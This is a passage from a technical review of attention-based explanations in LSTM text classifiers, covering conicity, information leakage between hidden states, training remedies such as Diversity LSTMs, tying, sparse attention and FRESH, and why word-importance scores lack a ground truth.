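Across all 14 of their datasets, the LSTM values lay between 0.43 and 0.77, well above the random values, so the hidden states of an ordinary LSTM clearly point in similar directions. However, the argument also depends on similar context vectors producing similar predictions, which they do not have to do.

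The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a mean of (10, 0) and a conicity of 0.995, but an output layer with $\theta = (0, 5)$ gives them token logits of 5 and −5. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a probability of 0.98, and swapping them gives 0.02. This happens because the output layer multiplies the large entry that the states share by 0 and the small entry in which they differ by 5. An LSTM's entries must lie between −1 and 1, but dividing the states by 20 and multiplying $\theta$ by 20 would meet this limit without changing the conicity or the logits. The toy model for "a dull film" is a milder case. Its conicity is 0.95, higher than any of the measured values, yet its token logits range from −0.2 to −2.8.

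Conicity can also be low when the attention weights have no effect on the prediction. Suppose a text has 100 hidden states, each with 0.5 in a different entry and 0 everywhere else, and every entry of $\theta$ is −6. The states are all perpendicular and the conicity is only 0.1, but every token logit is −3, so the probability is 0.05 whatever the weights are.

High conicity is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for attention to be irrelevant. The measured values suggest the same. BAbI 1 and SNLI have equal conicity, and Yelp's is slightly lower, yet erasing the most heavily weighted states changed the answer quickly in question answering. Conicity is computed from the states alone, without the output layer, but the prediction depends only on how far apart the states are in the direction of $\theta$.

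Conicity may still be a useful warning. If the states are almost identical in both length and direction, the token logits can differ much only if $\theta$ is large. Mohankumar and colleagues found that LSTMs trained to have lower conicity reacted more strongly to shuffled weights, so high conicity and similar token logits may often go together in practice. But anyone with access to the model can calculate the token logits directly instead of guessing from conicity.

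### What training does to the weights

Training changes the weights by adjusting the attention scores $s_t$. Differentiating the weighted average of token logits gives the effect of a small change in one score:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_t} = \alpha_t\,(z_t - z)$$

For a text with a positive label, training raises the scores of states whose token logits are above the current average and lowers the scores of states whose token logits are below it. For a negative label, it does the opposite. If all the token logits are equal, the derivative is 0 for every state, so the text provides no training signal about where to attend. The weights then depend on the initial parameters and on what the model learned from other texts. This may be why the weights on negative Diabetes summaries varied so much across random seeds in Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments.

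Technical settings can also determine whether attention becomes selective. Tutek and Šnajder found that scaled dot-product attention always ended up uniform with their software's default initial values, but became selective once they drew the initial query from a standard normal distribution. They suspect the default values were so small that the scores hardly differed.

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, used derivatives like these to predict which words would receive high attention scores. They analysed a two-class model that attends directly to word embeddings, without an LSTM. Their "polarity score" for a word is the same quantity as the token logit. They classed a word as positive or negative if it appears mainly in texts with that label, and as neutral if it appears evenly in both.

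With suitable settings, positive words should get positive token logits, negative words negative ones, and neutral words logits near 0. But both positive and negative words should get high attention scores, because a model that processes a single text computes its scores before making a prediction. It learns to attend to any word that tends to be decisive, since it cannot attend only to the evidence for its eventual answer. Sun and Lu found this pattern on SST, IMDB and 20 Newsgroups when they divided the dot products by 10.

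When they divided by 100 instead, positive words on SST received lower scores than neutral ones, but accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.2%. The weights had become nearly uniform, and the model relied on the average of the token logits, which was still informative. A heatmap of such a model could be misleading even though the model had learned sensible associations between words and labels.

The weights also have to sum to 1, even when a text contains no important words. In the SST text "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, but the neutral word "progress" had the highest score and so received an unusually large weight. Sun and Lu conclude that weights measure only relative importance within a text, and they recommend looking at the scores before the softmax.

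*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) proves a more favourable result for a similar model, also without an LSTM. The proof assumes that each text contains exactly one word that occurs only with that text's label, and that every other word occurs equally often with both labels. Under further technical conditions, if the direction of the attention parameters converges during training, the decisive word in each text receives the largest weight. Irrelevant words may tie with it, although the proof rules this out in some cases.

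This is a good account of how attention can come to highlight the right words. But the assumption excludes texts with evidence on both sides, which are the ones where high weights on both positive and negative words cause trouble.

### Positive weights on opposing evidence

Suppose a restaurant review mentions both good service and horrible food. A model gives 45% of its attention to the state at "good", which has a token logit of 2, and 40% to the state at "horrible", which has a token logit of −6. The remaining states have token logits of 0. The attention-weighted sum is 0.45 × 2 + 0.40 × (−6) = −1.5, which gives a 0.18 probability of a positive label, so the model predicts negative. "Good" is the darkest word in the attention heatmap, although its state made the negative prediction less likely.

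Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens. They removed the input with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its prediction fell, as it should if the input had supported the prediction. If the confidence rose, they counted a violation. They removed the input in three ways, by deleting it, setting its attention weight to 0 or replacing it with a blank, and averaged the results.

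Attention weights produced violations in 30.9% of cases, compared with 42.5% for a random explanation. Attention multiplied by its gradient, which is close to $\alpha_t z_t$, produced only 6.9%. These figures combine results from LSTMs, convolutional models and models that answer questions about images, so they are not estimates for LSTMs alone.

A violation does not always mean that the top state opposed the prediction. If the experimenter erases state $t$ and rescales the other weights, the logit becomes

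$$z_{\text{without } t} = z + \frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}(z - z_t)$$

Erasing a state raises confidence whenever that state supported the prediction less strongly than the average did. In the toy model, "film" has a token logit of −1.7, which is evidence for the negative label, yet erasing it moves the output logit from −2.23 to −2.45. The test also ignores the size of the change, so a tiny effect in the wrong direction counts as much as a large one.

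One of Liu and colleagues' comparisons avoids part of this ambiguity. They kept the size of each attention weight but gave it the sign of its gradient, which changes the predicted direction of an input's effect but not which input ranks highest. On Yelp, violations fell from 31% to 16%, so in at least 15% of cases the gradient and the removal test both indicated that the most heavily weighted input lowered the model's confidence. On AG News, this happened in at least 10% of cases. Violations also fell, to 15% on Yelp and 7% on AG News, when they multiplied attention by the size of the gradient without its sign. Attention here seems both to miss the direction of an effect and, sometimes, to put the most weight on an input with little effect.

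*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) arrives at the same missing factor mathematically. It analyzes a simplified transformer with one attention layer and a linear output layer, and derives formulas for two other kinds of explanation. One is the gradient with respect to a word's embedding. The other is LIME, which replaces random sets of words with a blank and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. The formulas differ in detail, but both have a leading term proportional to the attention weight times the output layer's score for that position.

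If that score is 0, the leading term is also 0 however large the weight is, and if it is negative, a positive weight goes with a negative contribution. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME capture more useful information than attention weights alone. Their formulas also explain why attention often correlates somewhat with these methods, since the weight is a factor in both leading terms. In their model, each position's vector represents only its own word and that word's position in the text, so the problem of the missing factor arises even without an LSTM.

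### From the hidden state to the word

In an LSTM, even the exact contribution $\alpha_t z_t$ comes from a hidden state. Suppose a forward-only LSTM processes "what a waste" followed by a full stop. The four positions have attention weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, and token logits of 0, 0, −2.9 and −2.9. The resulting logit is −2.61, so the probability of a positive label is 0.07. The state at the full stop contributes −2.32 of the logit, so its large weight accurately reflects the state's importance.

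But the full stop has no sentiment of its own. If the evidence in its state came from "waste", deleting that word would reduce all the token logits to 0 and raise the probability to 0.50. Deleting the full stop would leave the other three states unchanged and raise the probability only to 0.19. "Waste" has a leave-one-out importance of 0.43 and an attention weight of 0.10, while the full stop has an importance of 0.12 and a weight of 0.80.

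This may be what happens when attention falls on punctuation. Mohankumar and colleagues found the pattern not only on Yelp but also on Amazon reviews, where punctuation made up 10.5% of the tokens and received 34.0% of the attention, and on the Quora question pairs, where the figures were 11.6% and 23.0%. They suggest that the hidden states summarise the whole context instead of being specific to their words. That would make a full stop a convenient position to attend to, although they did not test what the states at punctuation marks contained.

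Tutek and Šnajder call the movement of information between positions "lateral information leakage". They believe it makes attention unreliable because a text classifier is trained only to predict the label, so nothing requires a hidden state to preserve information about its own word. With the attention weights held fixed, the derivative of the logit with respect to $h_t$ is $\alpha_t\theta$. Training therefore moves every state with a nonzero attention weight towards the correct label, including the states at neutral words. An LSTM can do this by carrying evidence from the informative words to the states at other words.

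The token probabilities are evidence that this happens. If each state depended only on its own word, a neutral word would have the same token logit in every text, so it could not favour the correct label in both positive and negative texts. Yet on AG News, the average token probability for the predicted label was 0.89. This may be partly because many words in a short news article reveal its topic. But in the plotted SST sentence, even the neutral words had token logits close to the final prediction, which is hard to explain without leakage.

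### Information about the word

Tutek and Šnajder also estimated how much a hidden state reveals about the word at its position. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is 0 if the two are unrelated. Mutual information is impractical to calculate for continuous vectors, so they selected 1,000 words and collected up to a million of their occurrences. They sorted the embeddings and the hidden states into 1,000 clusters each and calculated the mutual information between the two sets of cluster labels.

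For comparison, they trained a residual model, which adds each word's embedding to its hidden state. They consider its values close to the best one can realistically get. The table gives the results for the 1,000 most frequent words in models with additive attention.

| Dataset | Ordinary BiLSTM | Residual model |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.32 | 5.06 |
| IMDB | 2.46 | 5.00 |
| AG News | 1.94 | 5.47 |
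| 20 Newsgroups | 1.57 | 4.35 |
| Anemia | 3.71 | 5.25 |

The ordinary model's value was less than half of the residual model's on the first four datasets and about 70% of it on Anemia. A random sample of words, which included rarer ones, gave similar results. Tutek and Šnajder conclude that the ordinary BiLSTM filtered out or overwrote much of the information about its input words, so treating a weight on a state as a weight on the word is less credible.

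Low mutual information between a hidden state and its word is a reason to suspect leakage, but it does not measure leakage directly. A BiLSTM might give "superb" and "wonderful" the same hidden state because the difference between them is irrelevant to the label. The state would lose information about which word the BiLSTM had processed, but its attention weight could still be a good guide to the word's importance. A state could also preserve its own word perfectly while holding evidence from ten others. Adding the embedding to the hidden state guarantees that information about the word is available, but does not remove information from other words. The token logits of neutral words are stronger evidence of leakage than low mutual information.

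The two measures do agree about Anemia. Of these five datasets, it had the highest mutual information for the ordinary model and the lowest average token probability, and shuffling did the most damage on it. Leakage can weaken both assumptions behind a heatmap at once, because states that all carry the same prediction are interchangeable and no longer specific to their words. But the example with the full stop shows that a model can leak information and still depend heavily on its attention weights if only some of the states receive that information.

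### More LSTM layers

A second LSTM layer takes the first layer's hidden states as input. These states already combine information from several words, and the second layer mixes them again. We should therefore expect deeper models to have more leakage and to depend less on which final states they attend to.

As Tutek and Šnajder added layers to their models, shuffling lowered performance less, and so did replacing the trained weights with uniform ones at test time. The table shows the change in F1 with uniform weights, in percentage points.

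| Dataset | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | −2.8 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| AG News | −2.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups | −9.8 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| IMDB | −10.0 | −3.1 | −1.2 |

With three layers, uniform weights caused no measurable loss in performance on AG News or 20 Newsgroups. Uniform weights replace the weighted average of the token logits with a plain average, so the two averages must have led to the same decision on nearly every text. A heatmap of the three-layer model's attention may still highlight particular words, but weighting every word equally would hardly change the model's classifications.

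Extra layers also seem to make the sign of an explanation less reliable. On SST and Yelp, Liu and colleagues found that violations tended to increase for almost every explanation method as they added nonlinear layers, although they averaged the results over LSTMs and convolutional models. If nonlinear layers come after the attention layer, the logit is no longer a weighted average of token logits, so it can't be split exactly into contributions from the states.

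The evidence on depth is still limited because Tutek and Šnajder reused the one-layer models' training settings for the deeper models without tuning them.

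## Can an LSTM be trained so that its attention is more faithful?

An attention weight can mislead because the prediction hardly depends on it, or because the weighted hidden state holds information from other words. Researchers have tried to fix both problems through training. Mohankumar and colleagues made the hidden states less alike, while Tutek and Šnajder kept each state closer to its own word. Others changed how the model uses its weights, or built models that predict from a few selected words.

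### Making the hidden states less alike

Mohankumar and colleagues argued that when an LSTM's hidden states point the same way (high conicity), its attention weights make no difference to the prediction. They proposed two models with lower conicity.

The Orthogonal LSTM first computes a provisional state $\hat{h}_t$ with the usual gates. It then subtracts the part of that state that lies along the mean of the earlier states:

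$$\bar{h}_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} h_i, \qquad h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t\cdot\bar{h}_t}{\bar{h}_t\cdot\bar{h}_t}\,\bar{h}_t$$

The formula uses the sum of the earlier states, which points in the same direction as their mean. The network passes the corrected state on to the next position.

Suppose the states in the toy model for "a dull film" are the provisional ones. The correction changes "dull" from (0.8, 0.4) to (0.48, −0.24) and "film" from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.02, 0.33), and conicity falls from 0.95 to 0.63. With the same output layer, the token logit of "film", the score its state would produce on its own, rises from −1.7 to 0.24, because its evidence for the negative label lay mostly in the direction it shared with the earlier states. But the range of the token logits, which limits how far new attention weights can move the prediction, shrinks slightly from 2.6 to 2.4. Any gain in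 sensitivity to the weights therefore depends on how training adjusts the rest of the model.

The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary equations and adds conicity to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y\mid x) + \lambda\,\text{conicity}(h_1,\dots,h_T)$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct label $y$, and the second penalises hidden states that point in similar directions. Mohankumar and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 on SNLI, 0.2 on CNN and 0.5 elsewhere. The table gives accuracy in per cent and conicity for the ordinary, Diversity and Orthogonal LSTMs, in that order.

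| Dataset | Accuracy | Conicity |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.8 / 80.0 / 80.1 | 0.68 / 0.20 / 0.28 |
| IMDB | 89.5 / 88.5 / 88.7 | 0.69 / 0.08 / 0.18 |
| Yelp | 95.6 / 95.4 / 96.0 | 0.53 / 0.06 / 0.18 |
| Amazon | 93.7 / 92.9 / 93.0 | 0.50 / 0.05 / 0.16 |
| Anemia | 88.5 / 90.1 / 90.2 | 0.46 / 0.09 / 0.12 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 / 92.0 / 87.1 | 0.61 / 0.08 / 0.12 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 93.6 / 91.0 / 92.2 | 0.77 / 0.15 / 0.23 |
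| SNLI | 78.2 / 77.0 / 76.5 | 0.56 / 0.12 / 0.27 |
| Quora question pairs | 78.7 / 78.4 / 78.6 | 0.59 / 0.04 / 0.33 |
| bAbI 1 | 99.1 / 100.0 / 99.9 | 0.56 / 0.07 / 0.22 |
| bAbI 2 | 40.1 / 40.2 / 56.1 | 0.48 / 0.05 / 0.21 |
| bAbI 3 | 47.7 / 50.9 / 51.2 | 0.43 / 0.10 / 0.12 |
| CNN | 63.1 / 58.2 / 54.3 | 0.45 / 0.06 / 0.07 |

Conicity fell sharply on every dataset, and most accuracies changed by less than three points. The main losses in accuracy were on CNN, where the Diversity LSTM lost almost five points and the Orthogonal LSTM almost nine, and on Diabetes, where the Orthogonal LSTM also did worse. The Orthogonal LSTM gained 16 points on bAbI 2.

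On SST and IMDB, the Diversity LSTM's small drop in performance cancelled nearly all the benefit of reading words in context. It did about as well there as the context-free model, whose hidden states cannot combine information from different words. The Diversity LSTM is more useful on Amazon and Diabetes, where it stayed ahead of the context-free model by five points and almost seven points, respectively.

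Mohankumar and colleagues then repeated two tests from the dispute. On several datasets, shuffling the attention weights hardly changed the ordinary LSTM's output but changed the output of both new models significantly. Erasing hidden states in order of attention also flipped the new models' decisions much sooner than the ordinary LSTM's. The Quora pairs were an exception, which they attribute to the task requiring the model to go through the whole sentence.

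They ran the remaining comparisons only on the Diversity LSTM. In one, they trained an extractor to find a short set of words from which each classifier could still predict accurately. On SST, the share of attention on the extracted words rose from 35% to 62%, even though the extract shrank from 24% to 18% of the text. On Amazon, however, that share rose only from 35% to 40% while the extract grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so attention became less concentrated relative to the extract's length.

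The weights also correlated more strongly with gradients on most datasets. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.79 on Yelp and from 0.16 to 0.70 on bAbI 2. On SNLI it fell, from 0.58 to 0.51 with ordinary gradients and from 0.38 to 0.26 with integrated gradients.

Punctuation's share of the attention fell from more than a fifth to 3.1% on Yelp and 3.4% on the Quora pairs. On Amazon it fell by more than half, to 13.8%, still a little above punctuation's share of the tokens.

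Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps from the ordinary and Diversity LSTMs on 200 texts per dataset, with three people judging each text. The majority preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmap for 72.3% of the Yelp texts, 62.2% of the SNLI texts, 88.4% of the Quora texts and 99.0% of the bAbI 1 texts. These preferences are good evidence that the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps are more plausible, but not that they are more faithful.

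### Keeping each state close to its word

Tutek and Šnajder tested four ways to make a hidden state preserve more information about its own word. In the formulas, $e_t$ is the embedding of word $t$ and $\text{LSTM}_t$ is the ordinary output of the BiLSTM at that position.

- **Concatenation** places the embedding next to the LSTM's output: $h_t = [\text{LSTM}_t; e_t]$.
- **A residual connection** adds the two: $h_t = \text{LSTM}_t + e_t$.
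- **Tying** leaves the state as it is but adds $\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_t \lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$ to the loss, which penalises a state for moving away from its embedding. The setting $\delta$ controls the strength of the penalty.
- **Masked-word training** gives the LSTM a second task. It selects 15% of the words at random, hides most of them, and trains the LSTM to predict each one from the hidden state at its position.

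The table shows F1 in per cent for one-layer models with additive attention, and how many points it changes when the attention weights are shuffled or made uniform. Each cell gives the values for the ordinary model, concatenation, tying and masked-word training, in that order.

| Dataset | F1 with trained weights | Change, shuffled weights | Change, uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 / 83.7 / 83.5 / 82.8 | −5.0 / −4.7 / −18.0 / −15.6 | −2.8 / −1.9 / −7.0 / −5.9 |
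| AG News | 95.9 / 95.9 / 95.0 / 95.2 | −3.9 / −2.6 / −14.6 / −6.6 | −2.3 / −1.5 / −3.3 / −1.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 / 91.3 / 91.4 / 91.5 | −14.1 / −28.2 / −43.2 / −66.0 | −9.8 / −25.0 / −39.7 / −76.3 |
| IMDB | 88.3 / 88.3 / 87.1 / 87.5 | −13.4 / −14.0 / −43.3 / −26.5 | −10.0 / −10.2 / −56.2 / −22.8 |
| Anemia | 92.4 / 92.8 / 91.3 / 89.7 | −22.4 / −22.2 / −27.6 / −37.7 | −21.6 / −19.3 / −31.4 / −35.0 |

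Concatenation made little difference except on 20 Newsgroups, and residual connections performed similarly, possibly because both make the word's embedding available but don't stop the output layer from using evidence from other words. Tying increased sensitivity to the attention weights on every dataset and lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points. Masked-word training usually increased sensitivity too, but with scaled dot-product attention it reduced the loss from shuffling the weights from 6.5 to 5.4 points on SST and from 22.9 to 18.5 on IMDB, which means those two models became less sensitive.

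The largest drops in F1 are hard to compare because a tiny difference in the logits can determine whether F1 falls by about 20 points or about 90. If neutral words have token logits just below 0, moving attention onto them can push every text just below the threshold. The model then labels everything as negative and F1 falls to 0. If the logits are just above 0, the model labels everything as positive, which gives an F1 of about 67 on a balanced dataset.

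Other measurements are easier to interpret. On AG News, the average probability that a single hidden state would give the predicted label fell from 0.89 to 0.62 with tying, and on SST it fell from 0.71 to 0.59. More of the states were close to neutral, as we would expect if less evidence from other words leaked into them. The estimated mutual information between hidden states and words on SST rose from 2.32 to 4.87.

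Tying also worked in preliminary tests of deeper models. In a three-layer model on SST, shuffling lowered the score by 13.9 points with tying, compared with 0.7 without it. However, all of these tasks involve classifying single texts. A task like bAbI 1 requires the state at "garden" to hold information from "Sandra", so a strong tying penalty might reduce accuracy there. If every state equaled its embedding, the model would be context-free.

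The same researchers returned to the problem in *Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (2022). Tutek's doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model* (2022), describes experiments with three kinds of recurrent network, one to three layers and other forms of the tying penalty. Alongside F1, he uses the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label, which reflects changes too small to change the predicted label. The remedies lowered the F1 of models with altered attention by 0.14 and raised their Brier score by 0.07, averaged over datasets and models.

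### Can the training simply produce a good test score?

Mohankumar et al. and Tutek and Šnajder both consider attention more faithful when the model is more sensitive to the attention weights. Critics could call this circular, because a model trained to be sensitive will pass a sensitivity test whether or not its weights match the importance of the words.

Suppose an LSTM delays every word by one position, so that each hidden state holds only the previous word. In "a waste of time", the state at "of" holds "waste" and has a token logit of −3.2, while the other three states have token logits of 0. The model gives "of" an attention weight of 0.80 and each other position 0.067, so the probability of a positive label is 0.07.

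This model does well on the sensitivity tests. Swapping the weight on "of" with any other weight raises the probability to 0.45. Its states could also be perpendicular to one another, which would keep conicity low. But deleting the word "of" and rerunning the model leaves the probability at 0.06, because the information about "waste" moves to the state at "time", and so does the attention. Deleting "waste" raises the probability to 0.50. The heatmap therefore highlights the wrong word, and the tests don't detect the error because conicity, shuffling and the erasure of hidden states don't involve the words themselves.

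Other evidence also supports the Diversity LSTM. Agreement with gradients and attention on extracted words both improved on most datasets. Training does not directly optimise either measure, and both depend on which word belongs to which position, so circularity cannot explain all of the gains. On SNLI, however, agreement with gradients got worse even though conicity fell from 0.56 to 0.12.

Tying protects more directly against the delay, since it penalises a state that resembles the previous word instead of its own. But the improvement in mutual information is partly circular too, because penalising the distance between states and embeddings makes one more informative about the other. Tutek and Šnajder did not compare the attention weights with gradients or with the effect of deleting words, so the evidence that tied models rank words correctly is weaker than for the Diversity LSTM. They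 say that their remedies are not sufficient and that a single bad explanation could affect someone's decision.

A further doubt about masked-word training is that it favors states that mix in context, since the state at a hidden word's position must contain information about the surrounding words to predict that word. The training may still stop states from accumulating evidence for the label.

Sensitivity to the attention weights still matters, because if changing the weights has no effect on a prediction, they cannot show what the model relied on. Training can make predictions depend on the weights, but researchers still have to check separately that the weighted hidden states correspond to the displayed words.

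### Giving each word its own score

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, kept the contextual states but multiplied each one by a score that depends only on its word:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t\, g(x_t)\, h_t$$

In the simplest version, the model learns one number $u$ for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it, and sums the entries to get $g(x_t)$. A second version learns a separate number for each entry of the embedding. A third applies a small convolutional network to the scaled embedding. In all three, a word such as "good" has the same score in every text.

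They tested explanations by deleting words from the input, a test that the delayed LSTM above would fail. They ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient or by the product of the two, as Serrano and Smith had ranked hidden states. The table gives their BiLSTM results, averaged over five datasets and two types of attention. Ranges cover the three versions of the word score.

| Ranking | Decisions flipped by deleting the top word: ordinary | With word scores | Share of words deleted before a flip: ordinary | With word scores |
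|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 6.2% | 4.8–5.1% | 0.56 | 0.48–0.52 |
| Gradient | 6.5% | 10.9–12.5% | 0.44 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Weight × gradient | 8.3% | 12.8–13.6% | 0.44 | 0.16–0.20 |

The word scores made the raw attention weight slightly worse at identifying the most important word. A likely reason is that a state's contribution now depends on $\alpha_t$, $g(x_t)$ and the output layer's score for $h_t$, but an ordinary heatmap shows only $\alpha_t$. A word can receive most of the attention but contribute almost nothing because its word score is close to 0. The gradient with respect to the attention weight includes the other two factors, so ranking words by this gradient does show an improvement.

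Word scores had little effect on accuracy. With additive attention, the BiLSTM's F1 rose from 0.75 to between 0.77 and 0.80 on SST and fell from 0.89 to 0.87 or 0.88 on Anemia.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared weight times gradient in the new models with three methods that do not use attention, applied to models without word scores. Across all their encoders, the new models needed fewer deletions to flip a decision in 40 of 50 comparisons. Because each comparison involves two different models, this does not establish that weight times gradient ranks words better. The new models may be easier to flip, since the word scores also reduced the deletions the other three methods needed in most cases. A fairer comparison would apply all the methods, along with a random ranking, to the same model.

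### Forcing most weights to zero

A softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly 0. Sparse attention does, and its supporters hoped that it would reduce an explanation to a few inputs. One common version, sparsemax, chooses the probability distribution closest to the attention scores:

$$\alpha = \arg\min_{p}\ \lVert p - s\rVert^2, \qquad p_t \ge 0,\quad \sum_t p_t = 1$$

In the toy model, sparsemax gives a weight of 0 to "a", 0.845 to "dull" and 0.155 to "film", so the state at "a" contributes nothing to the context vector.

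Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether sparsity makes attention a better guide to how important each word is. They compared the attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out importance, for both the input words and the hidden states. The table gives Kendall's τ for their BiLSTMs, with softmax first and sparsemax second.

| Comparison | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
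|---|---|---|---|
| Words, gradients | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.45 |
| Words, leave-one-out | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.35 / 0.34 |
| States, gradients | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.78 / 0.98 | 0.80 / 0.97 |
| States, leave-one-out | 0.79 / 0.98 | 0.70 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.98 |

Sparse weights ranked the hidden states by importance almost perfectly, but much of this is automatic, because a state with a weight of 0 has no effect on the prediction and so has an importance of 0 by either measure. The word at that position may still affect the prediction, because its information may have reached a state with a positive weight.

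Meister and colleagues also measured how evenly the input words influenced each hidden state, on a scale from 0 (only one word influences it) to 1 (all words influence it equally). With sparsemax, the BiLSTM's average went from 0.71 to 0.72 on IMDB, from 0.75 to 0.68 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.93 to 0.91 on SST. Sparse attention therefore did little to stop the hidden states from mixing information from different words.

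Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may even make attention a worse explanation, and on IMDB its correlations with word importance fell as they made the weights sparser. The BiLSTM results on the other two datasets are more mixed, with a large gain in one comparison on SST. They acknowledge that Treviso and Martins found sparse attention helpful in 2020 under a different measure. The safer conclusion is that sparse weights don't reliably identify important words. The 2022 survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* summarises the study as finding that sparsity reduces plausibility, but Meister and colleagues did not ask people to judge heatmaps.

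Researchers now apply the idea to transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes methods that penalise the number of attention connections while maintaining performance, including one that fine-tunes an existing language model. In a small experiment in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), a sparse transformer adding two-digit numbers attended first to the digits being added, then to the carry digit only when needed. An ordinary transformer reached the same answers with attention spread widely. The sparse pattern is much easier to read, but readers already know which digits matter in addition.

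### Predicting only from selected words

Instead of repairing attention, a developer can remove most of the text before the prediction. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace joined their critics Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter to develop a method of this kind, called FRESH. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, divide the work between three components:

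1. A support model learns the task from whole texts. Attention, gradients or any other method then scores the words.
2. An extractor uses the scores to select a fixed share of each text, either as separate words or as one continuous passage.
3. A new classifier learns the task from the selected words alone, and also sees only selected words when it makes predictions.

Earlier systems trained the selector and the classifier together, which made the results unstable. FRESH trains them separately. The experiments used the transformer BERT and its variants, but the scheme would also work with LSTMs. The table gives mean F1 scores when the extractor kept the highest-scoring individual words.

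| Dataset | Share kept | Full text | Selected by attention | Selected by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Evidence Inference (findings of medical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Movies (long film reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| MultiRC (questions about a passage) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The method guarantees that the final classifier receives only the selected words, so deleted words can't leak into its hidden states. An attention heatmap from an ordinary BiLSTM doesn't provide this guarantee, even if 99% of the attention falls on one position.

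As Jain and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds even if the word scores are not faithful to the support model. Randomly chosen words would also satisfy it, although the classifier would probably be less accurate. Good accuracy shows that the selected words contain enough evidence for the label, but it does not show that the original model relied on them. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) uses FRESH to compare scoring methods. On Yelp, words selected by DeepLift, another attribution method, gave an F1 of 97.1, slightly above the 96.9 for full texts. This result supports using DeepLift to find useful words, but it does not show that DeepLift's scores are faithful.

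Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain why the extractor chose a selection or how the classifier used it. The film reviews average 728 words, so a 30% selection has about 218, and the method does not show which of them decided the prediction. If the classifier is a BiLSTM with attention, a heatmap of those 218 words has all the same problems as one of the full review.

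Deleted words can also affect the prediction indirectly. The classifier sees only the selected words, but the support model processes the whole text before the extractor selects them. In an extreme case, the extractor might keep "film" from every positive review and "movie" from every negative one. The classifier could learn this code and predict perfectly from words unrelated to the film's quality. Separate training does not reward the extractor for creating such a code, but it does not rule out weaker patterns of the same kind.

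## Why is there no ground truth for faithfulness?

A trained LSTM contains no number for how much each word in a text mattered to its output. Researchers can read all its weights and activations and rerun it on any altered version of the text, but to score each word, they have to decide what to compare it with and how to divide the effects that several words produce together. Different tests of the same attention weights often gave conflicting results, and researchers had no true scores to check them against.

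### Dividing the credit for "not bad"

Suppose an LSTM gives these logits to the review "not bad" and to versions with one or both words blanked out. A logit above 0 means a positive label.

| Remaining words | Logit |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| bad | −3 |
| not bad | 2 |

Removing "not" lowers the logit by 5, from 2 to −3, and removing "bad" lowers it by 3, to −1. Either removal makes the prediction negative, so both words matter. But the two effects add up to 8, while the whole review raised the logit by only 2.

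The sum is too large because leave-one-out importance counts the joint effect of the two words twice. On its own, "not" contributes −1 and "bad" contributes −3, so the combination must contribute another 6 to reach the total of 2. If the scores for the two words are to add up to 2, someone has to divide this 6 between them. If "not" receives a share $\lambda$ of it, then

$$\text{credit(not)} = -1 + 6\lambda, \qquad \text{credit(bad)} = -3 + 6(1-\lambda)$$

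| Share of the joint effect given to "not" | Credit for "not" | Credit for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | −3 |
| Half | 2 | 0 |
| None | −1 | 3 |

All three rows are consistent with the four logits, but they differ on which word mattered more and on whether "bad" supported the positive label, opposed it or did neither.

The equal split is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. It is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions, including that words with interchangeable roles receive equal credit. The conditions are reasonable, but they are requirements people place on the scores, not facts about the LSTM. In this example, the rule gives "bad" no credit, although removing the word reverses the prediction.

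The importance of a word also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the LSTM gives "not good" a logit of −2.5 and "not terrible" a logit of 1.5. The importance of "bad" in "not bad" is then 3 compared with a blank, 4.5 compared with "good" and 0.5 compared with "terrible", and all three values are correct for their comparisons.

In a forward-only LSTM, the hidden state at "bad" comes after "not", so it can hold the meaning of the whole phrase. If 90% of the attention falls on that state, the heatmap highlights "bad", but the weight is compatible with every split in the table.

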